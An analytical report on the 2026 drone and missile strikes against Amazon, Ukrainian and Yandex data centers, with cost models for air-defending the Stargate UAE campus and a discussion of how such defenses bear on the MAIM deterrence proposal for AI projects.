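Iran kept striking while Amazon was trying to recover. In late March, drone activity disrupted Amazon's Bahrain region again, though Nation Thailand couldn't confirm a direct hit (*AWS Bahrain data centre disrupted amid war-linked drone activity*, 2026). On April 1, Bahrain's interior ministry reported a fire at an unnamed company's facility after an Iranian attack. A source told the Financial Times that the strike had damaged Amazon's operations (Pattanaik, *Amazon’s Bahrain cloud centre hit in Iran strike, reports say*, 2026).

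That month an internal Amazon memo described several zones in the two regions as "hard down," meaning completely unavailable, and gave no date for their return, according to Morales's *Iranian missile blitz takes down AWS data centers in Bahrain and Dubai*. The article also says that Iran struck an Oracle data center. The UAE denied the Oracle strike, according to Ground News' *IRGC Claims New Strikes on Amazon Data Centers in Bahrain and Dubai*.

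On April 30 Amazon announced that restoring normal operations would take several months. It stopped billing customers in both regions and urged them to move their work elsewhere, according to Tom's Hardware's *Amazon’s Middle East data centers damaged by Iran drone and missile attacks*.

Full-scale fighting resumed in July, before those months were up. ICT Business, citing records from the conflict monitor ACLED, reports that Iran struck a data center at Askar in Bahrain on July 18 and 21 and another at Zallaq on July 24. The local operator Batelco runs the Askar site, which hosts Amazon equipment. *D'après les images satellite, l'Iran a bien détruit les data centers d'Amazon* (Loupia, 2026) reports that Bloomberg compared European satellite images with photographs from the Revolutionary Guards and confirmed damage at both sites. Drones may not have caused all the damage, since ACLED recorded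 only "projectiles" at Zallaq and w.media describes the July 21 attack as a missile strike.

Bahrain's defenses were probably weaker by then, because the spring fighting had used up most of its Patriot stock. In July, the U.S. was also letting through weapons that threatened no American lives, which could have left a data center undefended because few people work in one. But nobody has reported that crews held their fire over Askar or Zallaq.

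In September, six and a half months after the first strikes, Amazon told customers that it couldn't restore data held only in one of the Emirati zones or only in the Bahrain region. InfoQ's *AWS Cannot Restore Data Held Only in Damaged Middle East Availability Zones* (2026) reports that the damage in Bahrain had spread across several zones, more than Amazon had designed its services to withstand. The drone that landed near one Bahrain building in March can't by itself explain such widespread damage, and the later strikes probably caused much of it.

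Amazon still could not give a recovery date, according to Tom's Hardware's *AWS tells clients to abandon Middle East data centers*. New equipment would also be at risk. Iran's security chief warned in October that data centers would be targets if the fighting resumed, according to the Council on Foreign Relations' *Ukraine’s Attacks on Russian Data Centers Lay Bare a Global Risk*.

### Kyiv's data centers

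Russia began attacking Ukrainian data centers in late September. *Ukraine strikes third Yandex data center, disrupting digital services across Russia* (Antoniuk, 2026) reports at least six damaged, while *Ukrainian Drones Hit Yandex Data Center After Wave of Russian Attacks* (The Moscow Times, 2026) reports at least eight major ones hit in Kyiv. A strike on September 23 cut fixed-line internet to about 100,000 households in and around Kyiv. Russia claimed the data centers were supporting Ukraine's armed forces. Iran had made a similar claim about Amazon's data centers.

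Antoniuk doesn't specify which weapons Russia used, so the defenses are hard to judge. A data center lost to a drone would suggest that the city needed more of its cheap defenses, while one lost to a ballistic missile would result from the Patriot shortage.

### Yandex and Sberbank

Ukraine retaliated in October. By Antoniuk's count, its drones hit three of Yandex's six Russian data centers within four days. President Zelensky acknowledged the attacks on Russian data centers and said Ukraine was responding in kind.

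Yandex runs Russia's most popular search engine and sells cloud computing to about 64,000 customers. It also trains AI models on three supercomputers, Chervonenkis, Galushkin and Lyapunov. The next target belonged to Sberbank, Russia's largest bank.

| Site | Date | What stopped | AI supercomputers reported there |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yandex, Sasovo (Ryazan region) | Night of October 7–8 | The whole site, after a fire | Two |
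| Yandex, Kaluga | October 9 | Several modules | None |
| Yandex, Vladimir | Night of October 10–11 | The whole site | Galushkin |
| Sberbank | Week of October 12 | Nothing, because it was under construction | – |

On the night of the Sasovo strike, Russia said it had shot down 399 drones over 18 regions and Crimea. If it shot down 98 percent of the drones launched, eight got through, or 21 if the rate was 95 percent. Either number is small for such a large area, but the drones that got through included enough to close a data center.

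The defenders then had one day's warning before the strike on Kaluga, and three days' before the one on Vladimir, that Ukraine was targeting Yandex's sites. Both cities are within 200 km of Moscow and its dense air defenses. After the third strike, Maksut Shadayev, the digital development minister, said his ministry and the defense ministry were discussing how to protect such facilities. That suggests the sites had no dedicated defense when the drones came, or that it hadn't worked.

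After the first strike, users reported trouble with Yandex's cloud and document services, but its search engine and taxi service kept working. After the third strike, people in dozens of Russian cities and in Kazakhstan, Belarus and Armenia couldn't order a taxi or use banking services, according to the Russian outlet Astra, cited in ABC News' *Ukraine steps up strikes on Russia's tech infrastructure* (2026). Email, food delivery and payments also failed, and some smart homes stopped responding.

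Spare capacity could produce this pattern. Suppose a company has six equal data centers, each two thirds full, so its workload would fill four. It can lose two and still do all its work, but if it loses three, it has to drop a quarter of that work. Yandex's sites aren't equal and it hasn't published how full they were, but after half of them were hit, it told customers not to rely only on switching between parts of its own cloud.

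Yandex also arranged for Selectel, K2Cloud and VK Cloud, three competitors also inside Russia, to take in customers. By October 23 Ukrainian drones had also hit a server farm of VKontakte, the social network in the same group as VK Cloud, according to Euronews' *Ukraine hits Russian data centres in blow to Moscow's AI capabilities* (2026). It isn't clear whether the farm hosted any of the customers who had moved.

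### How long recovery takes

An industry source told Kommersant that replacement equipment for Yandex could take up to six months to arrive. The Insider's *Replacing equipment at Yandex data centers damaged by Ukrainian drones* (2026) relays that estimate and reports that the industry also expects higher prices for servers and cloud services. Experts cited by Euronews estimated that restoration would take months or years. Six months looks optimistic given Amazon's experience, though Iran hit some of Amazon's sites several times.

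Yandex restored data much faster than buildings. On November 10, a month after the Vladimir strike, it said it had restored access to 97.16 percent of cloud customers' data. The other 2.84 percent was lost because the equipment was too badly damaged and those customers had no backups on the platform, according to Meduza's *Yandex admits it cannot restore nearly 3% of customer data* (2026). Meduza gives the 2.84 percent as a share of all customer data in the cloud, while The Moscow Times' *Nearly 3% of Cloud Customer Data Permanently Lost After Drone Strikes* (2026) gives it as a share of the data the strikes affected, which would make the loss smaller. By December 2 Yandex had restored access to 99.99 percent of the files on Disk, its file storage service, according to Vedomosti's *«Яндекс» рассказал, как проходило восстановление после атак ВСУ на ЦОДы* (2026).

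Yandex said that customers who had turned on automated backups lost nothing. Amazon similarly said in its September statement that "most customers have been able to re-establish their operations in other regions" from backups or from data they could still reach.

The copy has to be somewhere the same attack won't reach. If accidents independently put each of a region's three zones out of service on 1 percent of days, two or more will be out together on only about one day in 3,400. If an attack gives each zone a 30 percent chance of being hit, the chance of losing at least two rises to 22 percent. Availability zones protect well against accidents, but an attacker with long-range drones can reach all three zones in a small country. This is the same common-mode failure as in the earlier leakage calculations, with data centers instead of interceptors.

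Data residency laws require some customers to keep their data inside the country. TeleGeography's *War in the Middle East, Damaged Data Centers, and Cloud Disruptions* describes their choice as keeping everything at home and risking its loss to a missile, or backing it up abroad and risking a fine. RUSI argues that moving data abroad makes a country more resilient, citing Ukraine, which kept expanding its digital public services under Russian attack.

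### The AI supercomputers

Yandex said on October 26 that all three supercomputers were unharmed and that it had moved them to safer places, according to The Moscow Times' *Yandex Supercomputers Unscathed After Ukrainian Strikes, Company Says* (2026). *Strikes on 20-petaflop supercomputers ignite foreign cloud migration* (Udinmwen, 2026) reported in November that the strikes had damaged supercomputers. Yandex knows the condition of its machines but has good reasons to play down any damage, and the fire at Sasovo closed the whole site. Yandex's account is possible, since a fire can destroy one hall and spare the next, but outsiders can't check it.

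The machines were still offline when Yandex made its statement, at least two weeks after the strikes. Even if every chip survived, the company lost at least two weeks of training time on them. The Council on Foreign Relations expects little effect on the global AI race, because Russia was already years behind. But the machines run on Nvidia A100 chips, which Russia can't easily replace, so any chips the fire destroyed would be a lasting loss.

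A banking app can run in another city within hours if a copy exists there, but training a large AI model takes thousands of chips wired together in one place. Although a developer can store copies of a half-trained model anywhere, it needs another cluster of similar size to continue training, and a company with only one such cluster has nowhere to do so. Yandex ended up physically moving the hardware. Backups would therefore protect an AI developer's past work much better than they would prevent delays.

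The scale is different too. The three Yandex sites had about 115 megawatts of capacity in total, an average of 38 each. If one drone shuts down 38 megawatts at a 1,000-megawatt campus, the campus loses about 4 percent of its capacity. A hit that closed a whole site in Russia might do little harm to a very large campus, or a lot, depending on how its owner designed it.

None of the sites was a dedicated AI campus with its own air defenses, so these attacks can't settle how well such defenses would work. They don't give a leakage rate for data centers either, because neither the attackers nor the defenders have published how many drones were heading for each building. The two drones that hit the two Amazon sites in the UAE may have been the only ones sent, or the only two of, say, twenty to arrive. The public record also overrepresents failed defenses. A fire at a data center makes the news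 within a day, while a drone shot down 10 km away is counted in a national total, often without anyone knowing its target.

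## Defending an AI data center as a priority asset

In April 2026 Iran's armed forces released a video threatening Stargate UAE, the first phase of a planned 5-gigawatt AI campus in Abu Dhabi. The video included a map purporting to show the site, captioned "Nothing stays hidden from our sight." The first phase will cost $30 billion, according to The Straits Times' *UAE revises AI data center plan after Iranian attacks, sources say* (2026), which carries a Reuters report. Its owners can afford much more protection than Amazon's buildings had in March, but a military commander decides where to place Patriot batteries, using a ranked list of assets to defend.

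### How a site gets on the list

In a theater of war, U.S. military staffs generally rank the sites on the critical asset list by three criteria. Criticality is how much losing a site would hurt the mission. Vulnerability is how easily an attack could damage it and how long repairs would take. Threat is how likely the enemy is to attack it, and with what.

The area air defense commander then matches that ranking to the available batteries, which produces the shorter defended asset list. Protection also varies among the listed sites, since crews may fire three interceptors at a missile heading for one site and one at a missile heading for another.

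The lists also change during a campaign. A port may rank near the top while troops are landing and much lower a month later. A company that expects to run a data center for twenty years can't base its plans on a ranking like that.

These criteria measure harm to the mission, so $30 billion worth of chips may rank below a cheap warehouse that holds the only spare radar parts. A data center can still qualify if the military depends on it. CSIS's *Data Is Now the Front Line of Warfare* reports that a March 11 strike disrupted soldiers' pay by hitting a data center linked to Iran's Bank Sepah that held salary data for the army and the Revolutionary Guards. FPRI's *Data Centers at Risk* (2025) goes further and calls the failure to treat data centers as national defense assets "a strategic blind spot." This claim is easier to accept for a data center that runs military software than for one that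 trains a commercial chatbot, but some do both, and outsiders often can't tell which kind they are looking at.

### Who else needs the batteries

The table compares the Emirati campus with the other sites that would need the same Patriots. The entries are general judgments, and the actual Emirati priority list is secret.

| Site | What its loss would cost | What it has without a missile battery |
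|---|---|---|
| Air base | The fighters that shoot down drones, among other aircraft | Concrete shelters, spare runways, quick repairs |
| City | Lives | Warnings and shelters |
| Desalination and power plants | Water and air conditioning for a city | Stored water and spare transformers |
| AI campus | Tens of billions of dollars and months of computing | Backups, concrete, other clusters |

Cities and water plants have the best claim to air defense. Gulf cities get most of their drinking water from desalination, often at plants that share a site with a power station, and stored water would run out if those plants were knocked out. An AI campus holds few people, and its customers can move some of their work elsewhere. By this reasoning, it belongs with refineries and ports, economic targets that a government would want to protect after its people and its forces.

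Two people familiar with the project confirmed to Reuters that the campus is near Al Dhafra Air Base, which hosts U.S. troops. This is an advantage because a battery guarding the base may already cover the campus, if it protects everything within 20 km as in the earlier example. But each missile aimed at the campus would use up interceptors that the base might need. The base also attracts attacks, and Iran targeted it during the war.

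### What a defense of the campus would cost

As first planned, the campus covers 26 square kilometers, the same area as a circle with a radius of 2.9 km and a circumference of 18 km. Eight guns spaced evenly around that circle would stand about 2.3 km apart. If each has a range of 3.5 km, at least three can fire at a drone wherever it crosses the edge.

The table lists prices for a defense package for the site. It uses export prices for the Patriot interceptors because the UAE would be a foreign buyer. A commonly quoted price for a Patriot battery without missiles is about $400 million, but that is for a battery with an older radar, so the table uses an assumed price of $600 million.

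| Part | Contents | Cost | Share of $30 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two Patriot batteries | Radars, launchers and command posts at $600 million each (assumed) | $1.2 billion | 4% |
| Patriot interceptors | 300 at $12 million | $3.6 billion | 12% |
| Short-range missile battery | Equipment at $150 million (assumed), 200 missiles at $1 million | $350 million | 1.2% |
| Counter-drone ring | Two Skynex systems with four guns each (number of guns assumed) at $190 million; 10,000 interceptor drones at $3,000; sensors and jammers at $80 million (assumed) | $300 million | 1% |
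| Concrete | Shelters for 30 large transformers (number assumed) at $3 million | $90 million | 0.3% |
| Total | | $5.5 billion | 18% |

At the U.S. price of $4.5 million per interceptor, the total falls to $3.3 billion, or 11 percent. Without any Patriots, the total is $740 million, or 2.5 percent. If the package needs 500 people at $100,000 a year each, crews add $50 million a year.

The cost of defense as a share of the campus's value also falls as the campus grows. If all 5 gigawatts cost as much per gigawatt as the first, the campus would be worth $150 billion, and the same defense package would cost under 4 percent of that. The package would not need to grow because the guns already surround the whole site and a circle 20 km in radius has 48 times the area of the campus.

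### Testing the package

The tests below use these assumptions:

- Every missile interceptor has an 80 percent chance of hitting, and the misses are independent.
- Interceptor drones and guns perform as in the earlier example of 100 drones, so 15 percent of ordinary Shaheds get past both. Each sortie uses up an interceptor drone.
- The short-range battery fires once at each remaining drone and again at any it misses. It reloads between nights.
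- Each Patriot battery can guide 18 interceptors at once, twice the limit listed for an older radar. Both batteries can reach every ballistic missile, but neither has time for a second try.
- Every weapon is aimed at the campus, all the radars work, and nobody else helps.

| Attack | Interceptors used | Cost to the defender | Average leakers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 Shaheds, one night | 29 drones, 2 short-range missiles | $2 million | 0.06 |
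| 100 Shaheds a night for 30 nights, with enough missiles | 8,820 drones, 540 short-range missiles | $590 million | 18 |
| The same, with 200 missiles | 8,820 drones, 200 short-range missiles | $250 million | about 290 |
| 12 ballistic missiles at once | 36 Patriots | $430 million | 0.1 |
| 36 ballistic missiles at once | 36 Patriots | $430 million | 7.2 |

A single raid of 10 Shaheds has a 6 percent chance of getting at least one drone past the defense package. If the same raid comes every night for a month, the chance of at least one hit rises to 84 percent, and the expected number of hits is about two.

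Nightly raids of 100 drones would empty the short-range battery after 11 nights, and 15 drones a night would then get through. To avoid this for a month, the owner needs 540 missiles in stock instead of 200, which adds $340 million to the package, or about 1 percent of the construction cost. Against jet-powered drones, at the lower success rates in the earlier example, the battery would need 63 missiles a night and run out in three nights. These cases are extreme, since a month of such raids takes 3,000 drones and the whole UAE reported engaging only 2,256 before the spring ceasefire.

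Ballistic missiles are harder to stop. Against 12 of them, the crews can fire three interceptors at each and have a 91 percent chance of stopping them all. Against 36, they can fire only one at each, and the campus takes seven hits on average, even though most of the 300 interceptors are still unused. A larger stockpile wouldn't help against that salvo, but an outer layer of defense would. If THAAD crews elsewhere in the country stopped half of the 36 missiles first, the Patriots could fire two interceptors at each of the rest, and the average number of hits would fall to 0.7.

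The damage from those hits depends on how much one missile destroys. If each missile that gets through destroys 38 megawatts of capacity, the average size of the Yandex sites hit in October, seven hits would destroy about 27 percent of the first phase's capacity, worth $8 billion. With no defense, 27 missiles would destroy all of it. This assumes that every missile hits a different hall and destroys it completely, so it probably overstates the damage both with and without a defense. Missiles could also land on the open ground between buildings, and the 32 that reached Israel's Nevatim air base did little harm.

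### The Emirati redesign

Emirati officials began reviewing their plans soon after the first Iranian attacks. By September, four of Reuters' sources expected a network of data centers across the country instead of a single campus. The first phase is expected to go ahead at the original site, with changes to protect it from air attack, and the rest will probably go elsewhere.

Three sources said the new design includes drone and missile interceptors and jamming equipment. Another expected blast-resistant concrete and more backup power and cooling. Officials are also considering building some halls underground and putting the most sensitive data, such as the military's, inside mountains.

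Reuters could not find out how close the plan was to approval or how much it would add to the cost. G42, the Emirati company that leads the project, did not deny the report and said work was "progressing as planned" and the details were under continuous review. All six sources were anonymous, but they included a U.S. official and industry executives briefed on the discussions.

Warner (2026) reports in *UAE infrastructure moves underground* that Dubai's planned new airport, like the campus, may go partly underground. If the government decides that both also need interceptors, they'll compete for the same supply.

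### What dispersal costs and what it gains

Training one large AI model across five sites requires sending data between them after every step. Suppose the model has a trillion parameters, the numbers that training adjusts, and each site computes a two-byte correction for each one, producing 2 terabytes of data per site. To combine the corrections efficiently, each site has to send about 1.6 times that amount, or 26 terabits. Over links that carry 10 terabits a second, this takes 2.6 seconds. If each step takes 20 seconds of computing and the chips wait for the exchange to finish, they are idle 11 percent of the time. In a $150 billion network, that is equivalent to leaving $17 billion of equipment unused.

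Links ten times faster cut the loss to about 1 percent, or $2 billion. Developers can also exchange data less often, or do it while the chips keep computing. Google said in 2023 that it had trained its first Gemini model across several data centers. Distance itself hardly matters, because light crosses 200 km of fiber in a thousandth of a second.

Dispersing a data center hurts its defense more than it hurts AI training. Splitting one site into five with the same total area increases the perimeter from 18 km to 40 km. If the sites are far apart, one Patriot battery cannot cover them all.

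An owner with five 1-gigawatt sites and only two batteries has no coverage at three of them. If the attacker knows which three, it can aim the same salvo of 36 ballistic missiles at those sites, and none will be intercepted.

| What one hit stops | Capacity lost, one campus with both batteries | Capacity lost, five sites with three uncovered |
|---|---|---|
| 38 megawatts | about 270 megawatts | about 1,370 megawatts |
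| The whole site | 5,000 megawatts | 3,000 megawatts |

Spreading a data center across several sites increases the damage from an attack if each hit does separate damage, because each site is left with too few defenses. Dispersal helps if one hit can shut down an entire campus, for example by cutting a shared power supply. An owner can get much of the same benefit on one campus by giving each block of buildings its own power and cooling, and then needs only one ring of guns.

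There are still good reasons to spread out. Later phases would be farther from Al Dhafra, a base that Iran attacks anyway. A developer that loses one of five sites can restart a training run from a saved copy on the other four. Yandex apparently couldn't do this while its supercomputers were offline.

### Hiding and burying data centers

Russia is considering camouflage for its data centers (Cawley 2026, *Russia wants to camouflage its data centers to stop them being bombed*). This might confuse a drone that steers by visible-light camera. But a large AI site turns nearly all the electricity it uses into heat, and paint doesn't hide that heat from an infrared camera.

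In October Russia's digital ministry drew up recommendations for three categories of data center and suggested nets for those already built, according to the Russian news site BFM.ru (2026). Nets have had disappointing results at refineries. The oil company Rosneft acknowledged in a leaked document that such measures couldn't guarantee protection from explosions or debris (Antoniuk, 2026, *Russian data centers face new security requirements amid Ukraine's drone threats*).

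Burying a data center would protect it more. Dmitry Sablin, a senior member of the Russian parliament's defense committee, proposed this in mid-October in an interview reported by the parliament's newspaper, Parlamentskaya Gazeta (2026). The technology outlet CNews (2026) reported that by November the state telecom company Rostelecom was working on underground sites and discussing one with the mining company Norilsk Nickel. Exhausted coal pits are another option.

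A buried data hall still has to get rid of its heat. A 1-gigawatt site cooled by air that warms by 15 degrees Celsius needs about 55,000 cubic meters of air every second. Water cooling needs less air, but the pipes still lead to cooling equipment on the surface, and the power lines also run to the surface. Concrete and interceptors would have to protect that equipment even if no weapon could reach the chips. Burial therefore suits small sites with valuable data, like the Emirati military's, much better than a gigawatt training site.

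Distance may protect Russia's data centers better. On November 24 President Putin ordered a program, due by the end of the year, to build data centers in coal-mining regions, above all the Kuzbass and Yakutia, CNews reported under a headline about "doomsday data centers." Safety may not be the main reason, since coal regions can also supply power. But the Kuzbass is more than 3,000 km from Ukraine. An ordinary propeller drone would need over 16 hours to reach it, giving defenders many chances to shoot it down. AI training doesn't have to happen near users, so it is easier to put an AI cluster that far away than a bank's payment system. The UAE can't protect its data centers this way because the whole country is within reach of Iran's short-range missiles.

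### Who may fire

The owner of a US data center may watch a hostile drone but generally may not stop it. Federal law treats drones as aircraft, so shooting one down can be a crime, and private companies may not jam radio signals. Congress long limited the power to stop drones to a few federal departments. The SAFER SKIES Act, part of the defense bill that became law in December 2025, extended that power to trained state and local police and prison officers, but not to private security guards.

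The new law is meant for small drones that threaten a stadium, a prison or a power plant. Police with a jammer could do little about a raid of Shaheds, which would be a job for the military. But a data center has no base commander, and even commanders of bases inside the country have limits on their authority. According to the U.S. Air Force, they act under standing rules on the use of force or under federal law, not under the authority of the regional command, unless a war plan is active or the national leadership has given an order.

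Impact Drones, a San Francisco startup, plans to keep interceptor drones in sealed containers at data centers, airports and power facilities. When sensors identify a threat, a drone launches automatically through the lid and steers by camera, so jamming satellite navigation doesn't stop it. One model is for slow, low-flying targets, and a turbine-powered model is for fast ones. The company hoped to start trial deliveries between July and September, according to ServerNews' *Impact Drones готовит автономные дроны-перехватчики для защиты ЦОД* (2026). An American data center could buy the containers, but under current law it would need a police or federal team to operate them.

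Russia has gone further in letting companies defend themselves. Until recently it banned the sale of counter-drone weapons to private buyers. Alexei Lukatsky, a consultant at the cybersecurity company Positive Technologies, told the state news service Vesti (2026) that the government had just relaxed the ban, but that companies had no specialists to do the work. He thinks data centers need protection as much as refineries do. He expects them to add jammers and other counter-drone equipment to the metal screens they use now, but doubts they will ever defend themselves against missiles, for which he says they will still need the state's air defenses.

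In the Gulf, the host country's armed forces control its airspace, while U.S. crews answer to their own commanders. Kuwait's accidental downing of three American F-15Es shows why neither would want a company firing on its own. Stargate UAE has unusually close ties to the state because Sheikh Tahnoun bin Zayed al Nahyan, who controls G42, is also the country's national security adviser. That probably gives the campus a better chance of getting onto the Emirati list of priority assets than Amazon's buildings had.

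### Who pays

Russia is making operators pay to protect their own sites. A decree Putin signed in late August lets the government temporarily take over critical infrastructure if its owners don't protect it well enough, including from drones. According to Antoniuk, Russian media report that the new rules also affect data centers, and some operators have begun protecting the equipment outside their buildings. The head of the hosting company RUVDS expects construction costs to rise a lot and customers to eventually share the increase. After the Yandex strikes, Kremlin spokesman Dmitry Peskov acknowledged to Vesti that the measures were expensive and said the government was discussing them with businesses.

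Threatening to seize data centers gives their owners a strong reason to spend money, but it can't provide a working air defense. Russia had 181 data centers in February, most of them around Moscow and St. Petersburg. Giving each the $300 million counter-drone ring from the Emirati example would cost about $54 billion. Smaller buildings need smaller rings, but many owners would still be better off sharing one with their neighbors or moving.

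Advocates for American companies want Washington to help protect data centers. Retired Rear Adm. Mark Montgomery told a House subcommittee that the resilience of data centers deserved as much attention as the debates over building them, according to Bloomberg Government's *Data Centers Confront Rising Cyber and Physical Security Threats*. Emily Harding of CSIS says that technology companies have large security departments but no air defenses. She proposes that the government share more intelligence with them and consider acting as a backup insurer if private policies don't cover acts of war.

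Insurance transfers losses without preventing them, but owners can use its price to help decide how much defense to buy. The Council on Foreign Relations reports that covering such assets in the Gulf is getting more expensive. If a policy on the $30 billion first phase cost 1 percent a year, a rate chosen only for illustration, the premium would be $300 million. If a counter-drone ring led insurers to halve that premium, the savings would cover the ring's equipment in two years.

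### Money or missiles

AFCOM, an association of data center professionals, repeats The Guardian's assessment that the strikes on Amazon mean "missile defense on data centers." The financial case for this is good. If the first phase of the campus loses its value evenly over five years, it loses $16 million every day it stands idle. The whole defense package costs as much as 11 months of these losses. Under the earlier rule, a $12 million interceptor is worth firing at a missile that would otherwise do more than $15 million in damage, and a second is worth firing if the damage would exceed $75 million. Wrecking even a tenth of one 38-megawatt hall would do about $114 million in damage.

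The objection is that the interceptors haven't been built yet. Three hundred Patriot interceptors are nearly half of a year's world production and almost all of the share left for buyers outside the United States. They are about 18 percent of the interceptors in the UAE's own Patriot order. In March, an Iranian news outlet linked to the Revolutionary Guards published a list of 29 technology sites in Bahrain, Israel, Qatar and the UAE that it called legitimate targets. Giving each site 300 interceptors would take 8,700, or more than 13 years of production. A campus that ordered its interceptors now would probably not receive them until 2029 or later, by which time the first chips at Stargate UAE would be about three years old and due for replacement.

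For now, every Patriot sent to a data center has to come from somewhere else. A government that takes one from a desalination plant risks a city's water to protect equipment that its owner can replace, though slowly. The owner could also train its most valuable models somewhere out of range and use the Gulf for work that can switch to another region within hours. Brookings' *The national security implications of building frontier AI data centers overseas* (2026) discusses which AI systems and tasks belong in which countries.

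The shortage matters much less for defense against drones, which can rely on interceptor drones, guns, concrete and short-range missiles instead of Patriots. The package without Patriots costs 2.5 percent of the cost of the first phase, and the strikes on Amazon and Yandex suggest that drones are the more likely threat to a data center. An owner in the Gulf should buy that package at its own expense, leave ballistic missile defense to the state, and design the campus on the assumption that some missiles will get through.

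A company that pays for a Patriot battery might still not be guaranteed its protection. The U.S. Air Force warns its base commanders that the area air defense commander may take control of any weapon that can deal with higher-priority threats. A government at war would probably treat a company's battery the same way, and could move it to a water plant when the data center needed it.

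## What defended data centers would mean for threats to strike AI projects

Iran, Russia and Ukraine struck data centers to hurt countries they were already fighting. *Superintelligence Strategy*, a March 2025 paper by Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, instead treats the threat of such strikes as a way to discourage a race for AI dominance. Hendrycks directs the Center for AI Safety, Schmidt used to run Google, and Wang then ran the data company Scale AI. They expect that if one country came close to building superintelligence (AI far better than people at nearly every intellectual task), its rivals would try to sabotage the project, fearing that the country could soon overpower them or lose control of the system. If every government expects this, none should risk an open bid for dominance. The three call this Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, or MAIM, by analogy with the Cold War's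 mutual assured destruction.

A state sabotaging a rival's AI project would first try covert operations that spoil training runs, then open cyberattacks, and physical attacks on data centers only if those failed. Each step would give the rival a chance to back down. According to *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* (Hendrycks and Khoja, 2025), the activity most worth deterring is a huge fleet of AIs designing the next generation of AI without human help.

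Physical attack works as a last resort only if data centers are easy to hit. Hendrycks and Khoja argue that they are, because advanced AI needs billions of dollars' worth of hardware in buildings too large and too hot to put underground easily. They add that protecting such sites soon would take so much time and effort that the owner would fall behind in AI. The amount of air needed to cool a buried gigawatt site supports their claim that such sites are hard to bury. A full defense of the Emirati campus would cost 11 to 18 percent as much as its first phase, which is expensive but affordable, so the wait for interceptors is the bigger obstacle.

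### What a defense takes away

Suppose two Patriot batteries guard a campus and can guide 36 interceptors at once, as in the Emirati example. A warning strike of three ballistic missiles would fail completely about 98 percent of the time, because the crews could fire three interceptors at each missile. A salvo of 36 would still score about seven hits. A leader who wants to stop the project can no longer send a few missiles along with an offer to negotiate. The leader is left with cyberattack, which Patriots can't stop, or a large, open attack that the other side may take for the start of a general war. The large attack is more dangerous to order, so the threat of it is less credible.

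A simple calculation shows how this affects the country building the AI. Let G be what it gains by finishing the project, L what it loses, beyond the project itself, if a rival stops it, and p the chance of being stopped. Going ahead pays if (1 − p) × G is greater than p × L, or

G > L × p ÷ (1 − p).

Here p is the chance that the rival orders a strike multiplied by the chance that it works. The numbers in the table are invented.

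| Situation | Chance the rival strikes | Chance the strike works | Chance of being stopped | Smallest gain that justifies going ahead |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No defense | 50% | 90% | 45% | 0.82 × L |
| Leaky defense, rival equally willing | 50% | 70% | 35% | 0.54 × L |
| Leaky defense, rival less willing because the strike must be larger | 20% | 70% | 14% | 0.16 × L |

This defense would usually fail against a determined rival, but it would greatly weaken the threat, mostly by making the rival less willing to strike. Some threat would remain, especially if the rival could keep attacking. For example, a six-month training run with a 5 percent chance of a damaging hit each week has only a 26 percent chance of finishing without one.

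The larger the country thinks the gain is, the less that remaining threat will deter it. If G is 100 times L, only a better than 99 percent chance of being stopped will deter it, and even a poor defense can keep a rival's chance of success below that. *Refining MAIM* (2025), from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute in California, makes the similar objection that a motivated state will accept the risk if the prize is permanent dominance and the penalty is a delay. *Seeking stability in the competition for AI advantage* (Rehman, Mueller and Mazarr, 2025), a commentary from the research organization RAND, argues that a country loses about as much by halting its AI program as by having a rival wreck it. That makes L small in the formula.

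Hendrycks and Khoja reply that a threat to strike can be useful even if it doesn't stop the project. It can steer a rival away from the riskiest methods, and whatever the rival spends on protection isn't available for research. These goals are more modest than preventing a bid for dominance, and a partly effective threat could achieve them.

### How long a strike would delay a project

MIRI doubts that any sabotage could do more than delay a determined country. Developers can restart a spoiled training run from a saved copy. Even Stuxnet, the computer worm that damaged Iran's uranium centrifuges, probably affected only 11 percent of those it could have reached. Bombers would have to hit many sites.

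The delay also shrinks if a country is adding chips quickly. Suppose its computing power doubles every year and new chips keep arriving on schedule, with somewhere to install them. If it loses a share s of what it has, it gets back to its old level in log₂(1 + s) years. Losing 90 percent sets it back about 11 months. A defense that halves the loss to 45 percent cuts the setback only to about six and a half months, so it saves less time than one might expect. (If the attacker also cuts off the supply of chips, the delay is longer. Hendrycks and Khoja think powerful states could block that supply for months or years.)

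In *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence*, Delaney, a researcher at the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, estimates about a 25 percent chance that MAIM will slow AI development by at least six months, his threshold for saying it has had an effect. He multiplies a 70 percent chance that China would expect to lose nearly all its power if the United States alone got superintelligence, a 60 percent chance that China would then act forcefully enough, and a 60 percent chance that the United States would back down. These numbers are personal judgments. They also cover cyberattacks, so his estimate for missile strikes alone would presumably be lower.

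If sabotage can't stop a project, a state may threaten something else that its rival values. MIRI calls this a shift from deterrence by denial to deterrence by punishment and considers it much more dangerous. Air defenses around data centers would encourage this shift, because a power station or a port might be easier to hit. MIRI would rather set the threshold much earlier, at the making of advanced chips or their concentration in data centers, while there is still time to check and respond.

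### Whether building a defense invites an attack

A rival can use satellite images to watch a defense being built. If the interceptors won't arrive until 2029, the rival has until then to strike before it loses the option. Hendrycks and Khoja want states to avoid protecting AI projects in ways that look like a drastic escalation. If a country protects its project anyway and refuses to negotiate, they think its rivals will have "ample confirmation" that it is hostile and could justifiably consider going further.

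In *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, Mazarr points out that nuclear deterrence was stable because neither side could win by striking first, whereas MAIM depends on both sides being ready to strike first. He would have the United States and China promise not to attack each other's AI projects, while hiding, dispersing, hardening and actively defending their own. Frelinger and Mueller (2026), in *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, also want to deter conflict by making the AI industry more resilient. Wildeford and Delaney, in *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work*, describe a harsher version in which the United States hardens its sites, conceals its progress and promises massive retaliation. They call it risky, but not obviously riskier than MAIM without clear agreements.

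Both sides of this argument could be right, because the temptation to strike may grow while defenses are being built and disappear once they are finished. Mazarr also expects superintelligence to arrive gradually, so that no single moment would justify a strike. If he is wrong, the construction period is more dangerous than he thinks.

The strikes of 2026 weaken the argument that defending a data center reveals hostile intent. An owner in Abu Dhabi who buys guns and interceptor drones now has an obvious reason that isn't hostile, though three hundred Patriots at every AI campus would be harder to explain. Guns and interceptor drones also do little against a major power's ballistic missiles, so a country could protect its data centers from Iran, or from terrorists with drones, and leave the larger threat that MAIM relies on mostly intact.

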